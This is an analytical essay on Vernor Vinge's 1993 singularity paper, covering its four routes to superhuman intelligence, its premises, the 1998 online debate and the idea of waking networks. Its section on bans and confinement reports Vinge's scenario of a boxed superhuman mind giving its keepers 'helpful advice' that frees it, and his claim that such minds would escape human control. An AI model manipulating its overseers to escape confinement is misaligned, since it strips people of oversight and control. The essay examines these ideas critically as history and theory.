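# Vernor Vinge's 1993 singularity essay and its four routes to superhuman intelligence

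## Vinge, the 1993 essay and its four routes

Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) was an American mathematician, computer scientist and science fiction novelist. In March 1993 he predicted that people would have the technology to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He called this event the Singularity and listed four ways it might come about: computers that become "awake", computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between a person and a computer, and biological improvement of the human mind. Later writing on the dangers of advanced AI has dealt mainly with the first.

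Vinge earned his doctorate in mathematics at the University of California, San Diego, in 1971. He taught at San Diego State University until 2000, when he retired to write full time after 35 years of publishing fiction. Locus magazine's *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024)* (2024) lists "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) among his notable early stories. Its hero is a chimpanzee with human-level intelligence because its brain is linked directly to a computer, so Vinge was writing about joining brains to machines 27 years before the essay. His novella "True Names" (1981) gave one of the first detailed pictures of cyberspace, and three of his novels won the Hugo Award, science fiction's best-known prize.

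### From a 1982 panel to the NASA paper

Vinge first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982, as he recalled in a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry. He reasoned that once a human-equivalent intelligence existed, things would soon be very different, and people could not know what would follow because the creative drive would no longer come from them.

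Thirty years later, in his 2012 talk *Who's Afraid of First Movers?*, Vinge said the episode took place in Pittsburgh and recalled a conversation on a river boat, which he thought took place after the panel. The roboticist Hans Moravec told him that the word was fine but that the unknowability depended on the observer. Someone who enhanced his own intelligence in step with the hardware, he said, would pass human level smoothly and understand what was happening throughout. "And I intend to ride that curve," Moravec said. If Vinge remembered correctly, he and Moravec were discussing the difference between building a superior mind and becoming one almost as soon as Vinge had proposed the term.

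Vinge first published the idea in January 1983, in a column of about 900 words for the popular science magazine *Omni*. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls it his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". He wrote that people would soon create intelligences, and he compared the transition to the space-time at the center of a black hole. As a novelist, he also complained that realistic stories about an interstellar future had become impossible, and that an author who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

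Ten years later, NASA asked Vinge to speak at VISION-21, a symposium that its Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored on 30 and 31 March 1993. According to the proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), the symposium met at a Holiday Inn in Westlake, Ohio, and the organizers chose four keynote speakers, including Vinge and Moravec, who had each made major contributions in two different fields. The NASA catalogue record says the symposium was meant to encourage thinking about the science that space exploration would need over the next thousand years. Vinge's paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity: How to Survive in the Post-Human Era*, was about the next thirty years.

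NASA's one-page summary of a discussion session with Vinge on the first day gives some idea of what listeners took from his talk. Rob Fisher, a sculptor who designed his work on computers, gave his own practice as an example of the talk's human-machine interface theme. Others raised the Internet and asked whether unequal access to it would divide society. Going by this summary, the session was about people who use computers and networks, and machines that think for themselves did not come up.

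The essay reached a wider audience in the Winter 1993 issue of *Whole Earth Review*. Stewart Brand, while guest-editing an earlier issue, had asked Vinge for his current views on the subject. Vinge replied that he had just presented a paper on it, then revised the paper and sent it in. In his headnote to the magazine version, Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), Brand wrote that the idea had haunted him since he read Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986). The magazine version is slightly more concise than the NASA one but presents the same four routes in the same order. Vinge also put the original online with a notice allowing anyone to copy it in full.

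Vinge introduced the concept of the Singularity in *Omni* a decade before the 1993 essay, though *Locus* credits the essay with introducing it. By his own account, the essay added a search for precursors, and two of them shaped his definition.

### What Vinge meant by the Singularity

Under this definition, technology creates intelligence greater than any human's, and existing models of the future fail as a result. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge expected this because superhuman minds would speed up progress, including progress in making still more intelligent minds.

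The word "singularity" is an analogy, which Vinge explained in his notes for a conference, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*. In mathematics, a singularity is a place where some regularity breaks down, though nothing there has to become infinite. In physics, it is a place where the rules change profoundly, so what lies beyond is harder to know or predict.

Vinge took the idea of accelerating technology approaching a "singularity," beyond which human affairs could not go on as before, from a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann that Stanislaw Ulam recorded in a 1958 tribute. The idea of an intelligence explosion came from the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in a 1965 publication that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, and so could build better ones.

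Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary technical progress in mind, which Vinge did not consider enough for the Singularity. Without superhuman intelligence, he wrote, the world would get a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. He also broadened Good's definition, which covers only machines. "Superhuman intelligence" in Vinge's sense could belong to a computer, an altered person or a group of people joined by a network, and any of these would bring on the Singularity. (Later authors usually say "superintelligence".) He offered no test for it, but he distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that runs faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind that is better in kind.

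### The four routes

Vinge set out the routes near the start of the essay, in this order:

1. Computers that awaken. Engineers build a computer that is "awake" and more intelligent than any person. Vinge imagined researchers who adjust a few parameters in a program, as they have done many times before with inert results, and are astonished by what they get.
2. Networks that wake up with their users. A large computer network and the people on it together become a superhumanly intelligent entity. Vinge's nearest existing case was Usenet, a worldwide system of online discussion groups, where the people who ran computer systems got help from one another. He thought the computer systems of 1993 would have broken down under their own complexity without this "group mind".
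3. Close interfaces between people and computers. The link becomes so intimate that the user can reasonably count as superhumanly intelligent. In his 2012 talk Vinge remarked that he could already look like an expert on cinema, so long as nobody saw or heard him typing. An interface that returned answers as fast as memory does would remove the typing.
4. Biological improvement of the human intellect. A drug or a genetic change that raised intelligence above its natural range would be a plain case. Vinge gave no example in his list.

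Vinge set different conditions for the four routes. The first two require something to wake up, which he never defines, although he mentions "self-aware machines" elsewhere in the essay. The third requires only that a reasonable observer would call the users superhumanly intelligent. The fourth requires an improvement on the natural human intellect, but he does not say how large. These differences make the routes hard to compare. A laboratory might know the day its computer met the condition, while a population with slowly improving interfaces might meet it without anyone noticing.

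Vinge wrote that science might reach superhuman intelligence by several means, and that this was a further reason for confidence that it would happen. Having several routes improves the odds only to the extent that they can fail separately. If each of the four has an even chance of success and they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1/2)⁴, or about 94 percent. If they all succeed or fail together, it stays at 50 percent. Vinge said that the first three depended largely on better computer hardware. In comments he added in 2003, which appear in a later reprint, *Technological Singularity* (2013), he conceded that the fourth did too, indirectly. The four routes therefore justified less confidence than their number suggests, since a long stall in hardware would have hurt all of them.

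Vinge also based his dates on hardware, extending the steady improvement in computers over previous decades. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years predicting such things within thirty years, so Vinge gave a specific range, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. In 2003 he still thought the range reasonable.

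### AI and intelligence amplification

Later in the essay, Vinge regrouped his routes. He observed that when people speak of creating superhumanly intelligent beings, they usually imagine an AI project, which tries to build a thinking machine separate from its makers. He contrasted this with "intelligence amplification", or IA, which reaches superhuman intelligence by extending people through networks and interfaces. IA covers the second and third routes. The essay's section on IA discusses living tissue only in projects that connect it to machines, such as nerve links for artificial limbs. Purely biological enhancement gets one line in the list of routes and no discussion of its own. By 2005, Vinge also counted bioscience as IA.

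Vinge thought intelligence amplification (IA) was very likely an easier route to superhuman intelligence than AI. Evolution had already solved the hardest development problems in producing the human brain, and improving a working mind ought to be simpler than finding out what a mind is and then building a machine that has all of it. IA was also already under way, mostly through engineers who did not think of their work in those terms. He argued that every improvement in people's ability to find and share information was, "in some sense", an increase over natural intelligence.

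Intelligence amplification (IA) is difficult to treat as a route to a definite event because Vinge did not say how much amplification would count as superhuman. He wrote that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get the top score on any written intelligence test in existence. If test scores were the standard, superhuman intelligence would already have existed in 1993, but the Singularity had not occurred. He must have meant something well beyond a person with a workstation.

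Vinge thought network and interface research deserved more attention because it held something "as profound" as artificial intelligence, and that the people doing it should know this. He did not want less money for AI, and he expected each field to borrow from the other.

### The later literature

His complaint had limited effect. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes a 2011 *New Yorker* article that described the Singularity as the moment when artificial intelligence becomes at least as strong as human intelligence. In the headline of its 2024 obituary, Popular Science described Vinge as an author who had warned of an "AI 'Singularity'". Vinge himself had not narrowed the idea. In a 2012 interview, which a blogger writing as Socrates quoted in *The Singularity and Schools* (2012), Vinge said he still held his 1993 view that the Singularity meant developing superhuman intelligence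 through technology "or becoming, ourselves, superhuman intelligent".

AI risk writing, meaning work since about 2000 on the possibility of catastrophe from advanced AI, has the same emphasis on machines. Its central authors are Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Singularity Institute (later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and those who built on their work. These authors already knew of Vinge when they came to the subject. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson organized an online debate about the essay, and Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* lists Bostrom, Good and Moravec among the people he invited. In his 2012 talk at the Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's conference, Vinge said that the range of possible ways to reach the Singularity was quite large and that people had not looked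 at it sufficiently.

Writers who concentrated on the awakened computer could easily have known about the other three routes. Slow technical progress may partly explain why those routes received less attention. But in 1993, before anyone could know which of the four would advance fastest, Vinge had already found that people who talked about superhuman intelligence usually had an AI project in mind.

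## The essay's argument that superhuman intelligence would end the human era

Vinge did not number his premises, but his argument has five, in roughly this order:

1. Computer hardware has improved steadily for decades and will keep improving until it rivals the human brain.
2. Largely as a result, people will create greater-than-human intelligence, probably between 2005 and 2030.
3. Once such intelligence drives progress, progress will be much faster, and it will include the creation of still more intelligent minds in still less time.
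4. Bans will fail, because anyone who ignores a ban gains an advantage over everyone who obeys it.
5. Confinement and built-in rules will fail too, so people will not control what these minds do.

Vinge concluded that the human era would end shortly after superhuman intelligence was created. I. J. Good had written that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vinge replied that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. He thought physical extinction was possible but perhaps not the most frightening outcome. He compared the possibilities to the ways people treat animals, and imagined human-equivalent minds being used as components of larger ones, some only for signal processing.

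The conclusion that the human era would end depends on all five premises. A reader who accepted the first two but rejected the rest would expect superhuman machines that changed the world slowly and stayed under control.

### Hardware, dates and the number of routes

To estimate how far computers were from the brain, Vinge drew on a 1992 workshop at Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker. A minority of participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Most agreed with Moravec that computers would match the brain's power in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032, which is close to the range Vinge gave for superhuman intelligence. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, which might leave computers short by a factor of ten billion.

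If hardware doubles in power every eighteen months, it takes about 15 years to gain a factor of a thousand and about 50 years to gain a factor of ten billion. Hardware would then match the brain in 2007 on the optimistic view and in 2042 on the pessimistic one, twelve years after Vinge's upper limit. Vinge also expected many false starts with the software, so he thought self-aware machines would appear only after hardware had substantially overtaken the brain. Even if hardware matched the brain in the late 2020s, a few years of failed programs would push self-aware machines past his upper limit.

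Vinge was more confident in his prediction because there were several routes to superhuman intelligence. Some invented figures show how much the additional routes can matter. Suppose the awakened computer has a 0.4 chance of success, networks 0.2, interfaces 0.2 and biology 0.1. If the four are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.35, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.65. If the other three can succeed only where the computer does, the chance that at least one succeeds remains 0.4.

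Because the routes share a need for better hardware, the chance that at least one succeeds lies somewhere in between. Suppose there is an even chance that hardware keeps improving, and that the first three routes all fail if it doesn't. To keep their overall chances the same, their chances if hardware does improve must double to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4. The chance that at least one of the three succeeds is then about 0.46. Adding the biological route raises this to 0.52 if biology is independent of hardware, or 0.47 if it needs the hardware too. The three extra routes would have added 0.25 to the computer route's chance if all four were independent, but with a shared need for hardware they add about half that or less.

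### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge began his case for faster progress with evolution. Animals adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests everything in the real world. People can test ideas in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations much faster still would, he argued, make the future as different from the human past as people are from the lower animals. Developments that people had expected in a million years, if ever, would probably come within a century.

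Weak superhumanity is a gain in speed alone. A mind a million times faster than its keepers would experience a year in about 32 of their seconds. Vinge guessed that such a mind would burn out after a few weeks of outside time, and in three weeks it would experience more than 57,000 years.

Vinge used a dog's mind to illustrate what strong superhumanity adds. He asked whether a thousand years of dog life, run at very high speed, would add up to any human insight. At a millionfold speed-up, those years would take less than nine hours, and the mind would still be a dog's. Vinge found it hard to say what a strongly superhuman mind would be like, but he expected it to communicate at bandwidths far beyond speech, copy and merge parts of itself, and grow or shrink its self-awareness to suit the problem. He thought most speculation assumed weak superhumanity, though strong superhumanity was the better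 guide to life after the Singularity.

The dog example also shows a gap in the argument. Vinge added in parentheses that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before running it at high speed. In that case the rewiring makes the difference, and speed helps only a mind that already knows how to do the rewiring. The evolutionary analogy gives a reason to expect fast minds to make quick progress on problems they can already work on, but it does not show that they can work out how to build a better kind of mind.

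### Bans, confinement and built-in rules

Vinge thought progress toward superhuman intelligence would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He argued that each advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that a law against it only ensures that someone else gets it first.

This argument is hard to reconcile with Vinge's claim that a superhuman machine would not be anyone's tool. A government that believed him would have no military reason to finish building one. The argument is stronger for the intermediate steps, because each is useful to whoever takes it, and even stronger if nobody can tell which step is the last. Vinge expected the arrival of superhuman intelligence to surprise even the researchers who caused it. He also assumed that rivals could not make and verify an agreement to stop.

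In notes he added in 2003, Vinge said that the chance to plan for the transition to superhuman control might depend on how fast it happens. A "hard takeoff" takes a few hundred hours, while a "soft takeoff" takes decades or perhaps more than a century. The hard takeoff he considered most nightmarish was an arms race in which two states, each with its own secret project, surrendered all human judgment in the last few hours.

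Vinge's argument about confinement was a reply to Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology. Drexler agreed that superhuman machines would come soon, but thought people could confine them or bind them with rules, and then examine and use their results safely. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house, with only limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly, so that ten years for the prisoner would be a little over five minutes for them. He argued that over some years of his own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free.

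The difference in speed also hurts the prisoner. If a master takes one minute to answer, the prisoner waits almost two years, which leaves plenty of time to plan but gives him very few exchanges to learn from. The masters could also switch the machine off while they studied a message for a month, which would cancel its advantage in speed. Advice too clever for them to judge would be harder to handle, because a machine is of little use if nobody ever follows its advice. The argument is therefore strongest for a mind that thinks better than humans, although the mind in Vinge's example only thinks faster.

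Vinge's model for built-in rules was Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, fictional rules that forbid robots to harm people. He believed that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, and that human competition would then favor the more dangerous machine. This part of the fifth premise depends on the fourth. It also assumes that making a machine safe greatly reduces its ability, which Vinge asserted without argument. If a safe machine were nearly as capable as an unsafe one, competition would do much less harm.

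### A world without a Singularity

Vinge also considered what people would see if he was wrong. The philosopher John Searle or the physicist Roger Penrose might be right to doubt that machines could think, or neurons might be as powerful as the workshop's pessimists supposed. Hardware performance would then level off in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the design work needed to improve it further. There would be some very powerful computers and impressive signal processing, but nothing would ever "wake up". People would probably regard the period as a golden age, but progress would end. The biologist Gunther Stent had made a similar forecast in 1969, and had said that transhuman intelligence would overturn it.

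By 2003 Vinge thought he had left out the strongest objection, which was that people might get hardware as powerful as they liked and still be unable to organize it into anything superhuman, because they would keep failing at large software projects. He proposed a half-serious law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which states that the greatest possible effectiveness of a software system rises only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of its hardware. Each doubling of hardware effectiveness would then add the same fixed amount to that limit, so exponential growth in hardware would produce only linear gains in what computers could do. He suggested watching how large software projects fared, and whether engineers succeeded in applying biological methods to very large networks and parallel machines. Vinge also lists a 2007 talk for the Long Now Foundation called "What If the Singularity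 Does NOT Happen?"

### The 1998 discussion

The most thorough early examination of these premises came five years after the essay, when Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's concept. Thirteen did, including Yudkowsky. Vinge answered them, and an open debate followed from 6 to 20 September 1998 on the Extropians email list, a forum for people who hoped to transform the human condition through technology. A 2013 anthology reprinted a set of the comments, starting with the novelist David Brin's.

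Bostrom complained that "the singularity" covered at least three separate claims. The first, verticality, is that technological development will at some point become extremely fast. The second, superintelligence, is that superhuman artificial intelligence will be created. The third, unpredictability, is that beyond some point people can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics. Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom could not tell whether Vinge's definition included them all, and so whether there would have been a Singularity if the first two came true and the third did not. Bostrom also limited the second claim to artificial intelligence, although Vinge's definition covered people and groups.

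Bostrom himself doubted Unpredictability. He argued that if nobody could know anything about the world after the Singularity, nobody would have a reason to try to bring the Singularity about in a desirable way. He thought observers could infer a good deal about what a superintelligence would do from the values of its builders, unless the builders made a serious mistake. He wrote that a superintelligence whose only goal was to turn the universe into park benches was quite possible, but that it was hard to see why anyone would choose to build it.

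Later writers defined the singularity in different ways. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) listed nine meanings of the term and credited Bostrom with first noting the three main groups. *Against the singularity hypothesis* uses a definition with three parts: some quantity, accelerating growth in that quantity, and a resulting discontinuity in human history. This definition does not include unpredictability, so it depends mainly on the claim about growth.

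#### Whether improvements get harder

Hanson disputed that claim, arguing that intelligence gets harder to improve if the easiest improvements are made first. Some people, he wrote, imagine an engineer who repeatedly makes himself 1 percent smarter. They assume that each improvement is equally hard and that a smarter engineer works faster, so his intelligence reaches infinity in a finite time. Hanson countered that students learn the most valuable concepts early, and the gains from further schooling eventually fall off. Factory workers also improve more slowly as they gain experience. Computers had in effect made engineers much smarter for decades, yet chip improvement had not accelerated, because design work had become harder too.

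A worked version of his example shows how much depends on this. Suppose the first improvement takes a month.

| Difficulty of each further 1 percent step | Course of improvement | Intelligence after eight years |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | Infinite after 101 months | About 20 times the starting level |
| Rises by 1 percent | Exponential, about 13 percent a year | About 2.6 times |
| Rises by 2 percent | Roughly linear | About 2 times |

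The three cases match a growth equation that Sandberg discusses, X′ = gX^φ, in which X is the level of knowledge, X′ its rate of growth, g a constant and φ the strength of the returns. When φ is greater than 1, X becomes infinite in a finite time. When φ equals 1, growth is exponential, and when φ is less than 1, growth is slower than exponential. The rows of the table correspond to φ values of about 2, 1 and 0. Although nothing real becomes infinite, Sandberg argues that a model that predicts infinite growth can still describe growth well until some other factor intervenes. Neither Vinge nor Hanson had a measurement of φ for the design of minds. Hanson's examples count against an explosion, but they all come from people of roughly constant natural ability, and Vinge argued that this would change.

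#### Max More's doubts about a sudden jump

The philosopher Max More accepted that human-level AI would eventually come. He doubted that superintelligence would follow quickly and almost automatically, or that everything would then change within weeks. Weak superhumanity would probably be easy, since engineers could run a human-level machine faster. But that machine would still have to wait for experimental results and for slower people to cooperate, and its imagination would still be limited. He pointed out that human cognitive scientists already have human-level minds and have not managed to raise themselves to a higher level. He thought the next large gain might take years, decades or even centuries.

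His strongest point is that more speed will not supply the rewiring that was missing in the dog example if nobody has better ideas about what intelligence is. His comparison with human scientists is less convincing, because they cannot easily alter their own brains and run the altered version an hour later, as programmers can with a program.

#### Vinge's replies

In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, quoted by Elon University, Vinge said that things beyond the Singularity were "completely unknowable". He later claimed only that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that it would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He still leaned towards the stronger view, but admitted that he had no decisive argument against Hanson's belief that people could understand such minds in a general way.

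Vinge replied to Bostrom that Verticality was only a plausible side effect of superintelligence, and he repeated the analogy with evolution. Hanson accepted the softer wording about understanding but questioned the timing. He wrote that most thoughtful people would grant that descendants a billion years from now might be hard to imagine, but Vinge expected such a change within a few years of the first superhuman AI. Hanson took the analogy to mean that progress speeds up as the processors involved get faster. He objected that progress had accelerated greatly over the past hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster over the past century without much effect on the rate of progress.

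Finney (1998) replied that the speed of computers might show only once they supply a large enough share of the world's total thinking. They might still be below that threshold, but within a few decades they could supply most of it. Hanson answered that this might make the economy double about every two years. That would be extraordinary by the standards of economic history, but he was not sure it was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

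Another participant, John Clark, argued that AI was only one path to the Singularity and that "you only need one path to go somewhere". Hanson objected that this was how such discussions broke up into lists of possibilities, none of which got enough criticism to make progress. His objection also applies to Vinge's use of the four routes, because a list can make a conclusion look safe even when nobody has tested any item on it.

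On 15 September Vinge ranked the outcomes he thought most likely. The first was a very hard takeoff from finely distributed computing, and the second was no Singularity because people fail to manage complexity. Intelligence amplification tied for third with "Metaman", the idea of society and its machines as one large organism. Hanson conceded defeat the next day, writing that he had hoped to examine a definite theory, but that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans. Hanson added that Vinge's dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast were not part of the concept, and that Vinge was not willing to defend them. This was a little harsh, since Vinge had offered an argument about speed, though not in a form that others could test.

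### Which premises hold for which routes

Vinge wrote as though the same runaway would follow whichever route succeeded. His premises do not fit the four equally well.

Vinge's hardware premise fits the biological route least well, because progress in biology depends on hardware only indirectly. The steady hardware trend behind his dates is therefore weak evidence of when biologists would succeed. A thinking machine needs enough hardware to replace a brain, while a network or an interface starts with people whose brains already work. The software failure Vinge feared most would therefore set back thinking machines more than networks or interfaces.

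Superhuman intelligence would most easily lead to faster progress if it were a machine, because its makers could raise its clock speed, test changes quickly and copy whatever worked. Sandberg notes that extremely rapid growth becomes likely if mental capital can be copied, as it could be with AI or brain emulation (a model of a brain run on a computer). Nobody can copy a genetically enhanced scientist, and children with improved genes would need some twenty years to grow up. Enhanced people could still speed up progress by building better machines, but the explosion would then come through AI, the first route. Vinge accepted some of this on the email list in 1998. He saw a high possibility of a hard takeoff with AI, thought intelligence amplification might develop slowly before becoming explosive, and expected Metaman to arrive gently.

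Competition applies to all four routes, since a country or company would want cleverer people as much as cleverer machines. It is probably strongest where the benefit comes soonest. A better interface is useful immediately, whereas a government that improved the intelligence of newborns would wait decades for its advantage.

The premise about confinement and rules applies only to machines. Drexler proposed confining devices, and Vinge imagines a prisoner in a house whose masters are outside. If a network and its users together become superhumanly intelligent, the users are part of the new mind, so nobody is left outside to guard it. A person with an implant or altered genes has legal rights, and no engineer can write Asimov's laws into them, although ordinary laws and customs still restrain them.

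How the human era ends also depends on the route. People could lose control of events to a separate machine, or they could become superhuman themselves. Vinge counted the second outcome, in which "humans themselves would become their own successors", among the best he could imagine, though he was less sure that it would be safe for everyone else.

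## Computer networks that wake up

Vinge described his second route, in which networks "wake up" together with their users, in a single sentence that can be read in two ways. The network might become a mind with its own awareness, separate from that of its users. Or the users and their machines might together think better than any person can, without any new awareness arising.

The 1993 essay supports both readings. Vinge wrote that if networking spread far enough into embedded systems, the small computers inside ordinary objects, it might seem as if "our artifacts as a whole had suddenly wakened". That sentence doesn't mention users, but later in the essay he recommended exploiting the Internet as "a combination human/machine tool", which includes them.

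The two readings require different evidence. A researcher would need a theory of what turns many parts into one mind to show that a network had a mind of its own. To show that a network and its users outperform individual people, the researcher only has to give both the same problems and compare the results.

### Vinge's evidence in 1993

Vinge's evidence was mostly about performance. His main existing example was the Usenet "group mind", and he also took the "very anarchy" of the net's growth as a sign of its potential. Usenet has an advantage because if enough administrators read about a fault, one of them has probably fixed it before. This advantage is real, but it comes from finding knowledge that someone already has, so it doesn't show that the group could think of something that no well-informed administrator could.

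Vinge also had hopes for groupware, software that helps teams work together over a local network. He suggested that designers treat the team as a "combination organism" and invent something like rules of order for it. The software might keep a group focused better than a meeting does, and separate members' expertise from their egos. He limited the proposal to working teams, warning that in a political setting the automation would simply enforce the power of whoever made the rules. He thought a successful team should be more effective than its members, but plenty of ordinary teams meet that standard without being superhuman.

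Vinge took his largest comparison from the biologist Lynn Margulis, who had described the biosphere as a data processor. He thought the Internet was repeating that process a million times faster, with millions of agents as intelligent as humans taking part. He also estimated that people were thousands of times faster than natural selection, which would make the net hundreds of times faster than a person, but neither figure came from a measurement. The comparison is also weak in a way that speed would not fix, because natural selection keeps whatever works without anyone having to agree on it, while people on a network argue, copy one another's mistakes and pursue their own ends.

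Vinge thought the Internet was advancing faster than any other project he listed under intelligence amplification and "may run us into the Singularity before anything else". But he wrote that even the most egalitarian version he could think of, an Internet that woke up along with all of humanity, "can be viewed as a nightmare", and he cited Michael Swanwick's novel *Vacuum Flowers*.

### Group minds and Digital Gaia

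Vinge later split the route in two. His 1998 ranking already had separate places for finely distributed computing and for Metaman, and ten years later he gave the two versions names and definitions. Zorpette, Horgan and colleagues (2008), in *The Singularity*, a special report for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, gave Vinge the last word. He expected the Singularity to come from some combination of five scenarios:

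1. The AI scenario: people create superhuman artificial intelligence in computers.
2. The IA scenario: people amplify their intelligence through interfaces with computers.
3. The biomedical scenario: people improve the neurological operation of their brains.
4. The Internet scenario: humanity, its networks, computers and databases become effective enough to count as a superhuman being.
5. The Digital Gaia scenario: the network of embedded microprocessors becomes effective enough to count as one.

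Both network scenarios depend on how effective the system is and on whether observers would consider it a superhuman being, much like the condition Vinge had set for interfaces in 1993. Neither requires the network to wake up. He kept the earlier language of waking only for Digital Gaia, where "reality itself would wake up", and he thought people would find this hard to deny because the everyday world would become so strange. He considered the Internet scenario the most likely to leave room for argument about whether the Singularity had happened.

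In his article for the Zorpette and colleagues report, the roboticist Rodney Brooks also wrote that some kind of general AI might already exist on Google's servers without anyone knowing. At the 2007 Singularity Summit he asked Peter Norvig of Google whether the company had noticed any unexpected emergent properties in its network, and Norvig said it had not. Norvig's answer is weak evidence against a hidden mind, because engineers watch a network for faults and delays and might not recognize anything else.

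In notes for a conference called C5, Vinge (2010) described Digital Gaia, a world where most physical objects can identify and locate themselves and communicate with any other object. Some can also alter their surroundings. None of these objects has to be intelligent. Reality then "becomes its own database", and software determines most physical outcomes. A bug might keep an airplane from taking off, which he thought could be a mellow alternative to a crash. But systems that had once been stable by themselves would depend on software to stay stable, and physical reality would become as volatile as financial markets. For a talk at an AI conference in July 2010, Vinge (2010) called Digital Gaia a "clearcut, credible path" to the Singularity.

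The C5 notes also contain Vinge's first attempt to classify online groups, under the heading "A new zoology". By 2012 he was calling them group minds and had extended the scheme. A group mind could have from two to seven billion members, last from seconds to a decade, and respond within microseconds or days. Vinge asked whether its goal was narrow or broad, who had started it, who governed it and why people took part. He allowed for groups that another group secretly controlled and for networks whose members did not know they belonged. He listed groups that steal, kill or blow things up under "malignancy". He most feared a nationalistic group mind in a large country, which might take control of policy from the government that had encouraged it.

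This scheme sorts groups by nearly everything except intelligence, so even if it is correct, it doesn't establish whether any existing group is superhuman.

Vinge made his strongest case for people plus the Internet at the 2012 Singularity Summit. He said he used to look down on crowdsourcing, the practice of dividing a task among large numbers of people online, because biology "doesn't have legs" when it comes to cognition. He changed his mind because of the size of the existing population. Seven billion "machines that can pass the Turing Test" were already running, he said, and hundreds of millions of them were already taking part. (The Turing Test asks whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation.) He thought people plus the Internet surpassed every earlier human intellectual institution and had a good chance of being the first superhuman intelligence to arrive.

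Vinge also expected this first mover to be fairly safe. He acknowledged that first movers in the biological past had done terrible things to potential competitors. But he did not expect people to wipe out their machines, because they cannot resist tinkering with them. And because this first mover would be "profoundly human", people would be well placed to guide whatever came next. When a listener asked how the crowd would reduce the risks of the other scenarios, Vinge said he was tempted not to answer, because the difficulty of the question was a reason to want a group mind. Digital Gaia scared him most. He had no opinion on how to cure the financial markets, let alone on how to handle a physical world that behaved like them.

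Vinge's confidence in a human first mover does not fit well with his other writing. In his July 2010 notes, he had warned that sudden intelligence amplification would not be especially safe because people are "naturally bloody-minded". His classification of group minds included gangs and terrorists. A first mover made of people would have human motives, which would help in some cases and make things worse in others.

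### Whether a network could become a mind

The simplest objection to a waking network is that connections alone do not produce thought. Broderick (2001), in *Excerpts from The Spike*, wrote that the world telephone network, despite its billions of switches, will never "wake up" when it reaches some critical density. He thought AI programs running on very fast machines might. Broderick mostly asserted this, but the way telephone exchanges work supports his claim about the network. An exchange connects callers and carries whatever they say. Adding more exchanges lets more people talk, but no part of the system uses the content of one call to change how it handles another.

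The same excerpt contains an opposing view from the writer Daniel Clemmensen. He expected people and the Internet to form a hybrid that would reach critical mass, perhaps around 2006, and then start rewriting itself. Within weeks, it would correct its defects and add memory, processing power and better programs. His date was wrong, but the telephone objection doesn't apply to his mechanism, because the network becomes more intelligent by altering its own programs. This also makes the hybrid behave much like a self-improving AI.

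A theory of consciousness makes the telephone objection more precise. In the 2008 IEEE Spectrum report, the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi argued that a conscious system must be a single integrated entity with a large repertoire of states. They compared the brain with the sensor of a one-megapixel camera. Its million photodiodes can each be on or off, so the sensor can form 2 to the power of one million patterns. But the photodiodes work independently, so dividing the sensor in half loses nothing, and on this theory it has no consciousness as a whole. Tononi's measure of integrated information, written Φ, is zero for the sensor and high for networks whose parts are specialized and closely connected.

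Most telephone calls are independent of one another in much the same way, so a telephone network should have little integrated information for its size. The Internet is harder to judge. Tononi noted that researchers can calculate Φ only for very simple systems, which leaves no practical way to apply the test to a large network. The theory also concerns consciousness, whereas Vinge's 2008 scenarios depend only on how effective a network is. A network might have a Φ near zero and still help its users solve problems that none of them could solve alone.

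Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, named Vinge's essay as the source of the waking network idea and asked whether the Internet could become "a virtual skull housing an emerging unified super-intellect". He wrote that the obvious objection is that machine intelligence is hard enough to build on purpose, so it is incredible that it would arise by itself, and he replied that it need not arise by accident. Over many years, people might give the Internet better search and filtering, richer ways of representing data, more capable software agents and better protocols for the agents' interactions. The Web would then have abundant computing power and everything else needed for explosive growth except one ingredient, and when someone added it the whole system might "blaze up with superintelligence".

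After making the scenario more plausible, Bostrom reclassified it as a form of artificial general intelligence. He wrote that a Web that becomes intelligent through better software converges with that path, which he had already discussed. This is reasonable if the software does the thinking, but it does not cover Vinge's other reading, in which the users do much of it.

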